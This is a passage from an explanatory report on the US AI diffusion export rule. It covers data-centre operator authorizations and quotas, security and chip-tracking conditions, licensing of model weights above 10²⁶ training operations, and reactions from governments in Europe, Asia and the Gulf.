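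A company from a Tier 1 country could apply for either the universal or the national authorization. The national authorization was open to companies headquartered or located almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

The company that owned the chips had to apply for authorization. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes in its questions and answers that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the computer security and use the computing power. An owner that could not vouch that every condition was met had to name the other companies and get written commitments from them. If another company operated the chips, it needed its own authorization. An Emirati fund that owned chips in Kenya and hired a South African company to run them would have needed two national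 authorizations for a single site.

Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives these divided arrangements as BIS's reason for splitting the programme. The arrangements explain why BIS wanted to know who was responsible for what, but not why it reserved the universal authorization for Tier 1. The main difference between the two parts of the programme seems to be how far BIS trusted the operator's home country.

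BIS was inconsistent about which government should give assurances for a national operator. In the section on applications, it wrote that assurances from the country where the operator wanted to build "may be sought". In the conditions, it made a national operator from Tier 2 eligible only if the United States had an arrangement with "their government", which seems to mean the government of the company's home country. For an Emirati fund building in Kenya, the first passage refers to Kenya's government and the second seems to refer to the UAE's. A universal operator could get approval without any assurances. But if its host country had an arrangement with the United States and either side cancelled it, BIS could stop the operator from working there.

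The four departments that judged applications under the 2024 programme also judged these. Under *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, as reproduced online by CustomsMobile, approval required a unanimous vote, so any one department could block an operator, while removal required only a majority. BIS intended to decide complete universal applications within 30 days and promised not to add to the published conditions at that stage. It set no deadline for national applications and could add requirements depending on the country. A company that BIS turned down could still apply for ordinary licences.

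Universal operators did not need a new approval for each site, but they had to notify BIS in advance. One passage required 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data centre. Another required 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country, and BIS could respond to that notice by requiring a licence or adding conditions.

### The 25, 7 and 50 per cent limits

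BIS allowed universal operators to put at most 25% of their total computing power outside Tier 1, and at most 7% in any one country outside Tier 1. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. BIS calculated an operator's total by adding up the TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned.

Suppose that an American company owns the equivalent of one million H100s. It can put:

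- at most 500,000 outside the United States;
- at most 250,000 of those in Tier 2 countries;
- at most 70,000 in any one Tier 2 country.

To place all 250,000, the company would have to build in at least four Tier 2 countries, because three countries at the 7% limit would hold only 210,000. It could put another 250,000 in allied countries, even all in one country. A Japanese company of the same size would have the same limits in Tier 2 but could keep everything else in Japan.

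The 70,000 chips would have been about 40% more than Malaysia's allocation for 2025 through 2027, and they would not have counted against it. Four such companies could together have put 280,000 H100s in Malaysia. The limits affected the large American cloud companies mainly by making them keep most of their growth outside any one country, and less by capping the number of chips in that country. An operator already at the 7% limit in Malaysia would have had to add 93,000 chips in other countries before adding another 7,000 there.

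Small operators had little use for the universal authorization. Under it, a French company with 20,000 H100s could have put only 1,400 of them in Poland. The small-order exception would have let it import about 1,700 a year without accepting any of the security conditions.

BIS was to measure the 50% share on the dates of the operator's half-yearly reports, but it gave no dates for the other two shares. The timing could matter to a company that closed an old American data centre, because its share abroad would rise even if it installed nothing new abroad.

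### Quotas for national operators

BIS gave national operators fixed quotas, which applied to each company in each country. The table converts them into H100s.

| Period | Quota (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
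| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, whole year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The quotas applied to the total number of chips in place, not the number added each quarter. A company with 40,000 H100s in March 2025 could therefore add 20,000 in the following quarter. Lost and broken chips no longer counted towards the quota, as under the country allocation.

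The first quota was 80% of a Tier 2 country's allocation for all three years, and the last was more than six times that allocation. BIS also did not limit the number of national operators in a country, so two approved companies in India could have held 640,000 H100s between them in 2027, in addition to whatever other buyers had imported under India's allocation. BIS therefore controlled a country's total mainly by deciding which companies to approve.

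A universal operator could place no more than 7% of its chips in any one Tier 2 country, which is 70,000 for an operator with a million H100s. From the third quarter of 2025, a national operator would have been allowed more than that in a single country. To match the national operator's 2027 quota, a universal operator would have needed about 4.6 million H100s in total.

The largest national projects might still have outgrown their quotas. If a company filled the 2027 quota with GB300s, the chips would draw about 150 megawatts before cooling. G42 and Khazna were planning 406 megawatts, though not necessarily all for AI chips. Operators also could not plan far ahead, because the quotas covered only three years and companies usually expect to use a data centre for much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the three-year schedule would give companies predictability, but declined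 to set figures for later years because security needs and the industry were changing.

### Owners, lenders and partners

BIS put the conditions for approved operators in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces. Most applied to both kinds of operator. Several concerned the company's owners and partners, because a hostile government that controlled an operator could use that control to gain access to its data centres.

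An operator could not have ties to military or military-intelligence organisations, including through joint research. The requirement did not name any countries, but BIS asked applicants only about ties to the governments and armed forces of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would also look for ownership, control or influence connected with those countries, using criteria from the manual for American companies that handle classified contracts. It would consider the operator's finances, its senior managers and any history of unauthorised technology transfers.

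Approved operators also had to follow the US rules on outbound investment as if they were American companies. Those rules restrict investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. The condition extended to parent companies, so a sovereign wealth fund that owned an operator would have had to follow the rules for its own investments in China.

An operator had to report to BIS any stake held by a person or company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS exempted only stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, and only if the operator's shares traded mainly on an exchange in Tier 1. For any company worth more than $100 million, $1 million is the lower figure, so a cloud company worth $2 trillion would have had to report a Chinese shareholder with one millionth of its shares. The operator did not have to remove such a shareholder, but it did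 have to find out who held its shares, which is difficult when investors buy through funds and brokers.

### Chinese chips and network equipment

Operators had to show that they had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced AI chips and advanced network equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, which in practice mostly meant China. The same applied to equipment and services on a US Federal Communications Commission list of security risks, which includes products from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

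All of a data centre's traffic passes through its network equipment, so a manufacturer with hidden access could copy data or shut the site down. Security is a weaker reason for the condition on AI chips, because an operator could have kept Chinese chips in a separate building. That condition would also have denied Huawei potential customers for its Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's.

BIS did not define a "dependency", so it is unclear whether one old Huawei switch would have counted. In the application, BIS asked only for a plan to "limit" such equipment. A duty to remove it could have been expensive for an operator that belonged to a telephone company. The start of the paragraph covered parents and subsidiaries, and if the removal duty did too, the telephone company might have had to replace much of its own network.

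### Computers, buildings and staff

BIS required approved operators to secure their data centres to a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP is the government's programme for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest level. Its controls come from NIST 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. BIS also required nine listed controls, including a security operations centre and tests in which people try to get into the building.

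These measures were meant mainly to stop hackers from stealing AI models, training methods or customers' data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. Operators also had to keep logs of how customers used their systems and follow National Security Agency guidance on running AI systems securely. Extra rules applied to storing the most advanced models.

To prevent theft and tampering, BIS banned windows in the rooms that held the servers. It also required either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also needed a plan to prevent the seizure of chips. Guards could do little if a government decided to take over the building, so assurances from the host government probably offered more protection against that threat than anything the operator could do.

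Employees can get around many of these protections, so BIS required a vetting plan for everyone with access to the building or its systems. BIS wrote that operators should not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for an organisation on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties, or for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for other companies from those countries needed additional checks.

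Read strictly, this excluded a Lebanese engineer who had once worked for a ministry in Beirut, and perhaps a Russian whose only link to the armed forces was compulsory service. Both could still have worked in the building with an escort, but an escort is hardly practical for someone who enters the server rooms every day.

### Keeping track of the chips

An approved operator could use the chips only in its own authorised data centres and needed BIS's permission to resell them. BIS also tried to prevent diversion to prohibited users at each stage of a chip's life. The operator and its supplier had to plan a secure shipment, record who held the chips along the way and count them on arrival. The operator had to report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days. At the end of a chip's useful life, the operator had to dispose of it in a verifiable way.

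BIS relied on regular counts to track chips between delivery and disposal. On 1 February and 1 August each year, the operator had to report how many advanced chips it had at each data centre, and how many had failed, disappeared or moved. A separate inventory of chips received under the authorization was due on 15 January and 15 July. National operators also had to include a list of their current customers. The 2024 programme had required a customer list from every applicant, but the diffusion rule dropped that requirement for universal operators.

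An operator that was diverting chips could file false reports. BIS could inspect the operator's records and premises, and it asked national applicants how they would verify that chips had not left the country, giving ping times to nearby secure servers as an example. A ping time is how long a message takes to reach a computer and come back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 200 kilometres away. If someone moved a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 25 milliseconds.

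Ping times work less well over short distances and could hardly distinguish a chip in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. The check also needs proof that the reply comes from the right chip, because another computer in the same building could answer in its place. BIS did not address either problem. It asked applicants for an overview of their ability to verify location, but set no minimum accuracy or frequency for the checks.

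### Human rights

Applicants needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so. Once approved, they had to ensure that nobody used their chips for censorship, arbitrary surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. They also had to deny access to military and intelligence customers from arms-embargoed countries, and to any others BIS identified.

The threat here came from an operator's customers, which might include the host government. This condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a cloud company can check who its customers are and how much computing power they use, but usually cannot see what they use it for. Many customers would leave if it could. BIS made the operator responsible for the result without explaining how much checking would be enough.

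### Cost and feasibility

Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, objects that American companies faced ceilings on where they could put their own computing power, and calls the whole framework "unworkable". A defender could point out that the universal authorization spared these companies separate licences and the country allocations, though the diffusion rule had created most of those burdens.

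A better defence is that, in return, an American company would have had to report the chips in its Malaysian data centre and guard them to a set standard, which BIS had not required before. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how likely theft or diversion was at sites run by large American companies, which already had strong reasons to protect expensive equipment.

The cost of compliance would have varied widely between operators. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sold cloud services to US agencies under FedRAMP High, so they knew the standard and the assessors. A new operator in Kazakhstan would have had to become familiar with both. It could have rewritten its staff policies in a few months, but it would have had to rebuild any server hall that had windows.

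BIS made some allowance for newcomers by accepting a credible plan from companies with no track record and by not requiring an actual FedRAMP authorization, which is intended for companies that sell to the US government. It also gave operators until 15 January 2026 to meet the conditions on computer security, buildings and staff vetting. These allowances gave operators time but did little to reduce the eventual cost of compliance. Many of the local operators that stood to lose most from the country allocation would also have found it hardest to meet the conditions for a national authorization.

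It is also doubtful whether BIS could have checked compliance in dozens of countries. The yearly outside assessments would have saved it some work, but they covered computer and building security, not chip counts, for which BIS would have depended on operators' reports and its own inspections. The penalties were serious, though, since BIS could withdraw an operator's approval in one country or everywhere and refuse it licences.

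### Applications and approvals

Companies could apply to become approved operators from January 2025. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to exporters, announced new electronic filing codes for shipments to these operators, C76 for universal operators and C77 for national ones.

BIS probably never approved an operator under the 2025 terms, because it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that carried out the repeal, states that the framework "has never been enforced", but BIS could have approved an operator in early 2025 without enforcing the rule against anyone. BIS publishes the names of approved operators in supplement no. 7 to part 748, although an operator could use its approval letter before its name appeared there.

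The conditions stayed in the regulations after BIS announced that it was abandoning the policy. CustomsMobile still showed them in supplement no. 10 in August 2026, 15 months later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS removed most of the diffusion rule that November, including, according to Gayed, the data centre authorizations. By then BIS had started approving individual buyers in another way. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule that eased export controls on the United Arab Emirates but limited access to advanced AI chips there to approved companies and organisations.

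## Licences for model weights and limits on training abroad

The diffusion rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as computer files, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

### Why BIS controlled weights as well as chips

BIS reasoned that a hostile government could get most parts of a model other than its weights fairly easily, because developers often publish the basic design or competitors can work it out. Training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. A government that could not buy those chips could instead obtain a copy of weights that someone else had trained, so controls on chips alone would have left a gap.

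Weights are also much easier to move than chips. Unlike a chip smuggler, someone who steals one set of weights can make any number of copies and send them anywhere. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that gains permanent access to everything a model can do. The developer could not cut off that access, and the organisation could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

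### Counting training operations

The new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The technical notes to the entry, in BIS's published rule, explain how to count them for a simple network. If a model has N parameters (weights and similar learned values) and the developer trains it on D pieces of data, the total is

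6 × N × D.

Training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the model's output, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

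BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because developers already stored smaller models around the world and foreign companies offered similar ones. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that xAI had used several times 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025.

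Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, counted towards the total. Collecting and preparing data normally did not. But if more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that had generated the data and, if that model's weights were unpublished, the operations that had trained it. Without this rule, a developer could have trained one large model, used its output to train a second, and counted only the second.

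Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and spends 30% of them on text from a closed model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The total is at least 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the new model needs a licence, although neither model would have needed one alone. If the text came from another company's model, the developer might be unable to calculate this total, because companies rarely disclose how many operations they use.

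### Open models and the moving floor

Entry 4E091 did not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now". Small companies and independent researchers could build on them, and outsiders could test them for dangers. BIS also thought that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

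A company could also fine-tune an open model and keep the result secret without needing a licence, within limits. The entry allowed additional training of up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.)

BIS saw little reason to restrict a closed model if anyone could download a better one, so it added a floor that would rise as open models improved. The floor was the number of operations needed to match the most capable open model using the most efficient published training methods, with capability measured by performance on a range of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations than the floor did not need a licence, even if its training took more than 10²⁶.

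Suppose an American company wants to send the weights of a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to a customer in India, and needs a licence to do so. Another developer then publishes a stronger model, which would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match using the best published methods. The floor rises to 3 × 10²⁶, and the first company no longer needs a licence under 4E091, though it would for a closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If someone later publishes a training method that needs fewer operations, the floor does not fall, because BIS wanted exporters to be able to rely on it.

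The company could determine itself whether its model fell below the floor, using guidance from BIS or any technical opinions published by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS to decide.

The preamble describes the floor more simply, as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. That is a different test, and the difference mattered within a week of the rule taking effect. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. DeepSeek had built it from an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold.

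DeepSeek also published a description of its methods. Under the entry's wording, R1 would therefore probably have left the floor far below 10²⁶ and exempted no closed models. A closed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would still have needed a licence even if it performed worse than R1, though the preamble suggests that BIS meant to exempt such a model. The floor worked better if open models caught up by using more computing power than if they caught up by using it more efficiently.

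### Who could receive the weights

BIS sorted countries into three groups for chips, but in effect only two for model weights. It would review applications to export weights with a presumption of denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside Tier 1, whether the recipient was a Swiss hospital or a Chinese defence company. There was no equivalent of the country allocation for chips, presumably because a recipient needs only one copy of a model.

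Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could receive weights without a licence under License Exception AIA, and could store them anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. An American developer could therefore keep a copy in its own data centre in Brazil, but was very unlikely to get a licence to sell one to a Brazilian company. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a company storing weights under the exception had to meet the security standards for computers, buildings and staff that applied to approved data centre operators, even if it had not applied to become one. Read literally, this included sites in London or Tokyo. Storing weights in Virginia involved no export, so an American developer did not have to meet the standards there.

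Some of the standards were specific to weights:

- The owner had to store them on devices that no other organisation used.
- It had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, and limit how fast data could leave through it.
- If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the owner had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined function such as answering users' questions.

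A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Six months is about 16 million seconds, so for a model of that size the last condition would apply to any interface that could send more than about 63 kilobytes a second. That is slow for a data centre, where copying a terabyte can take minutes. It is also less than a popular chatbot sends its users, which is probably why BIS allowed faster interfaces if they served only one purpose.

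US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. BIS exempted the permanent staff of companies headquartered in Tier 1, so an American laboratory did not need a licence under this control to let its permanent employees from India or China work with the weights.

### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS extended the control to foreign models through a new foreign direct product rule. Earlier rules of this kind covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. The new rule covered model weights, which it treated as a product of the data centre servers used to train them.

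If a French company trains a model in Paris with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s, the new rule places the model's weights under US law, which already covers the chips. The company can send the weights to a German firm under License Exception AIA if that firm stores them securely. To send them to a firm in Warsaw, it needs a US licence, with a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model on chips outside US control does not change these requirements.

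Gibson Dunn called the scope of the rule "breathtaking" because few large closed models would fall outside it. The firm also doubted that all foreign developers would learn of the rule, or accept US licensing authority if they did. As written, the rule required even a company in Beijing that had trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips to get a US licence before giving the weights to another company in the same city, though BIS would have had little chance of finding out about the transfer.

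The rule did not cover models trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction. A developer that found enough of these chips could avoid the control, although in early 2025 it was difficult to find enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

### Training for customers and training abroad

A foreign company that can rent a cluster and download the results does not need to import chips or weights. BIS addressed this partly through "red flag 28", a warning to cloud providers in its know-your-customer guidance. A red flag is a sign of a possible violation that an exporter should investigate before going ahead.

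The preamble gives the case of an American subsidiary of a foreign company. For example, a Swiss drug company's subsidiary in Boston might rent a cluster in Texas to train a model above the threshold. Giving the weights to the subsidiary is not an export, but the subsidiary may then send them to its parent in Basel. BIS said that the cloud provider should ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply, or it risked aiding a violation. This was much weaker than a ban, because a customer could deny any plan to export the model and the provider had no obvious way to check what happened to the files later.

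Without permission from BIS, approved data centre operators could not train a model covered by 4E091 "in whole or in part" outside Tier 1, or rent out computing power for a company headquartered outside Tier 1 to train one. An American operator therefore could not split such a training job between Malaysia and Texas. Buyers using License Exception AIA had to make a similar promise about renting out their chips. A Tier 2 company that was not an approved operator could train such a model on its own chips, unless BIS prohibited this in the company's licence. It could keep and use the model, but needed a licence to pass on the weights.

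Approved operators could fine-tune a controlled model outside Tier 1 if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance was 10²⁶, enough to train a new model up to the control threshold. That was generous for adapting a model to a local language or an industry. It might not have covered newer methods of building reasoning models, in which a model is trained further by attempting problems after its initial training. In July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much computing power for that stage of Grok 4 as for the initial training. BIS did not say whether this later training counted as fine-tuning.

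These limits did not restrict ordinary use. A Brazilian bank could send questions to an American model through an application programming interface (API), which returns answers without giving access to the weights, and could rent chips to run a finished model. Under the rule, BIS would prohibit these services for approved operators only if it put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

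In November 2026, BIS introduced a narrower restriction on remote access, aimed at foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It does not cover the Swiss and Brazilian customers in these examples.

### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that, for a given design, models trained with more computation perform better, but said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The proxy is practical because developers plan the number of operations before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether they will need a licence. They can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test.

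Computation is a guide to capability only for a given design, and designs and training methods change quickly. R1 showed in the rule's first week how much a developer could do with a small fraction of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. A fixed threshold would therefore have missed a growing number of capable models over time, while still covering some that others had overtaken.

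General performance is also an imperfect measure of danger. BIS's example of a risky system was a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could help non-experts make weapons. Such a model can be far smaller than a general chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had recognised this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, but entry 4E091 included only the general one.

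The exemption for open models raises a different problem. A company could lawfully have published controlled weights for everyone, even though BIS would almost certainly have refused it a licence to give them to a single Chinese customer. BIS could reply that few companies would give away a model that had cost them hundreds of millions of dollars, but the expense does not deter a developer that gains from publishing, as DeepSeek and Meta evidently thought they did. The case for controlling closed weights therefore depended on open models staying well behind, which BIS could monitor but not ensure.

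The rule would have been hardest to enforce against theft and secret transfers, since weights can leave a country without passing through customs. BIS had a better chance of enforcing it against lawful businesses. Very few companies could afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in early 2025, and most of them had good reason to comply because they were American or needed a steady supply of American chips. For those companies, the storage standards may have mattered more than the licences. A developer that already refused to sell its weights would have lost little from a ban on selling them, but it would have had to protect its copies abroad to a standard that an outside party checked.

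## How governments responded

Some Tier 2 governments resented the diffusion rule for ranking them below countries they regarded as their equals. Some feared a shortage of chips, and some thought uncertainty about the rule would drive investors elsewhere. At least in Europe, the rule's terms support the complaint about rank much better than the fear of a shortage. In Portugal, the uncertainty drove investment elsewhere before the rule was in force.

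### The European Union and its single market

The European Commission objected on 13 January 2025, the day the White House announced the rule. Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade, said in a joint statement that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in the United States' own economic and security interest. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised the matter with the Biden administration and hoped to settle it with the next one.

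In their *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, the foreign ministers of the Baltic states, all in Tier 2, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and said they feared for their own AI industries. Members of the European Parliament raised a similar objection with the Commission and debated it on 11 February, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

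The division of the EU affected shipments of chips more than access to computing power. In Euronews (2025), the analyst Antonia Hmaidi wondered whether an importer in Austria would need a licence for chips from another EU country. It would have needed one for a large order. But an Austrian company could still have rented H100s in a German data centre for any purpose except training a frontier model.

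Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. The largest were in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, all in Tier 1. But their owner, the EU's EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, has its headquarters in Luxembourg, which was in Tier 2. Read literally, the headquarters test could have stopped the Joint Undertaking from using the exception for allies, even to buy chips for a machine in Germany.

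### Loss of status

Poland objected mainly to its rank under the framework. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister, said that Washington had not told Poland about the decision, which he called "incomprehensible". PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) also quotes him as saying the US administration "does not understand that it has a loyal ally". He wanted the United States to treat all EU countries alike. After a Polish deputy foreign minister spoke to the American ambassador, the United States agreed to political and technical consultations.

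Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, was more relaxed in May, the day after BIS announced it was dropping the rule. He called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said the quota was five times what Poland needed, according to PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*. "But we were annoyed there were some categories and groups," he added. He had raised the subject with the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio.

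The decision also surprised Portugal's government, according to ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases*. A source told ECO News that the government had sent counter-arguments to Washington, though the two ministries the outlet asked did not comment. Rui Oliveira, who directs a computing centre at the University of Minho, thought the main harm was to Portugal's reputation, because anyone looking at a map of Europe would see that all of the country's neighbours were exempt and wonder what was wrong with Portugal.

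ECO News attributed the decision to Portugal's closeness to China, whose government holds large stakes in Portuguese companies, including the energy company EDP and the grid operator REN. This is plausible, but in 2023 Portugal had effectively banned Huawei from its 5G networks, going further than most EU members. The American embassy in Lisbon would not explain the decision.

Other governments did not get an explanation either. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior European Commission trade official, told members of the European Parliament on 19 February that the United States "has simply not given us an explanation for their choice". Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy* reports that some members were annoyed that he did not know more. In a Reuters story carried by Froggyweb, Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, made a similar complaint about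 the Biden administration but called the Trump administration "very constructive".

The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked whether the US was acting for security or out of a wish "to slow down development in Switzerland", quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. By April his officials had hired the law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

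This complaint was well founded. BIS had neither explained its choice of countries nor set out a way to join Tier 1, so a government in Tier 2 could not know what it would have to change, or whether any change would be enough.

### Loss of chips

In Europe, the fear was mostly of a future shortage. Standerski said that Poland was using less than 10% of its new limit and that the rule would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026 but would be a problem in the long term (Notes from Poland, 2025). *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* reports that Poland had about 5,000 advanced chips, mainly in universities and research centres (Wójtowicz and Zaręba, 2025).

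Even this comparison makes Poland look closer to the cap than it was, because chips already installed did not count towards the allocation.

Portugal was even further away. Its national supercomputer, Deucalion, has about 130 graphics chips. Oliveira told ECO News that if anyone in Portugal bought 1,000 H100s, the purchase would get wide media coverage. The small-order exception would have let a buyer import that many in one year without a licence.

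The Swiss non-profit CH++ estimated that Switzerland's allocation would cover about 16,500 of the latest chips and that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use about 60% of them. That share comes to a total processing performance (TPP) of 474 million, or an average of about 24 million per company over three years. The small-order exception allowed each company 26.9 million every year, so a company in this group with average demand could have bought all its chips without using any of the Swiss allocation, provided that it ordered directly from an exporter.

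The Swiss national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which have about the same TPP as H100s. A second machine of that size would have used about a fifth of the allocation. The centre that runs Alps told Swissinfo that it had enough chips for now but that the restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, years for which BIS had set no allocation.

The long-term worry is more plausible. Wójtowicz and Zaręba thought 50,000 chips would be enough for Polish developers to train an effective model but not for companies to build leading ones, so Tier 2 countries might have to import the best models. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that these countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". Hmaidi told Euronews that Portugal was not about to buy large data centres but might be in five years.

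An approved national operator's 2027 quota, equivalent to about 320,000 H100s, would have been more than enough for any plan that Poland or Switzerland had announced. But the operator would have had to meet all the security conditions, which CH++ expected many organisations to find difficult. Even then, it could not have trained a model above BIS's threshold in Poland without permission. Sankowski's conclusion is therefore better supported as a comment on those training limits than on the number of chips.

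### The countries closer to the cap

CSIS expected the cap to affect countries outside Europe most, especially Malaysia and India. Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times in March 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. He and the digital minister set up a task force to tighten the rules for data centres. The request concerned the diversion of chips to China, which was already a concern before the diffusion rule, so it is unclear how much the rule influenced Malaysia's response.

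In Singapore, members of parliament asked in February about the effect of the American controls. In its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, the Ministry of Trade and Industry said it expected little effect on Singapore's own chip industry, which mostly makes older kinds of chips for appliances, cars and industrial equipment. But it said the diffusion rule affected access to H100s.

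The ministry and Singapore Customs then issued an advisory to companies on 4 April about export controls on chips and AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Trade and Industry and Customs issued joint-advisory on export controls*. They told companies to check buyers against sanctions lists and watch for red flags (Singapore Customs, 2025). One of the advisory's stated aims was to support "continued access to leading edge technology for legitimate companies". Singapore was evidently trying to show that it was a safe place to send chips. This was close to what BIS wanted from government assurances, but the advisory was not a commitment to the United States.

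India's government was buying computing time on a large scale while the rule was pending. On 30 January its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that suppliers would provide about 18,700 AI chips for a national programme, including about 12,900 H100s. Those H100s equalled about a quarter of India's allocation, though many were already in the country and would not have counted against it. The private data centres planned in India were a bigger problem. In February, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump agreed to draw up a roadmap for American AI infrastructure in India and to cooperate on access to AI processors. They did not mention the diffusion rule in their joint statement.

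Israel lost more standing than most countries. Like Taiwan, it had been exempt from the 2023 licence requirement, but the diffusion rule put Taiwan in Tier 1 and Israel in Tier 2. Wójtowicz and Zaręba questioned the omission of Israel and Switzerland from Tier 1. It is unclear how hard the Israeli government pressed for a change.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences even before the rule. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and chairman of G42, met Trump in Washington in March. News reports listed access to American chips among his aims. After the visit, the White House announced that the Emirates had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

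It is hard to tell how far either Gulf government objected to the tiers themselves rather than to the licence requirement it already faced. A place in Tier 1 would have removed both problems, but a direct agreement with Washington could also have done so. Both governments began signing chip agreements with the United States in May.

### Uncertainty for investors

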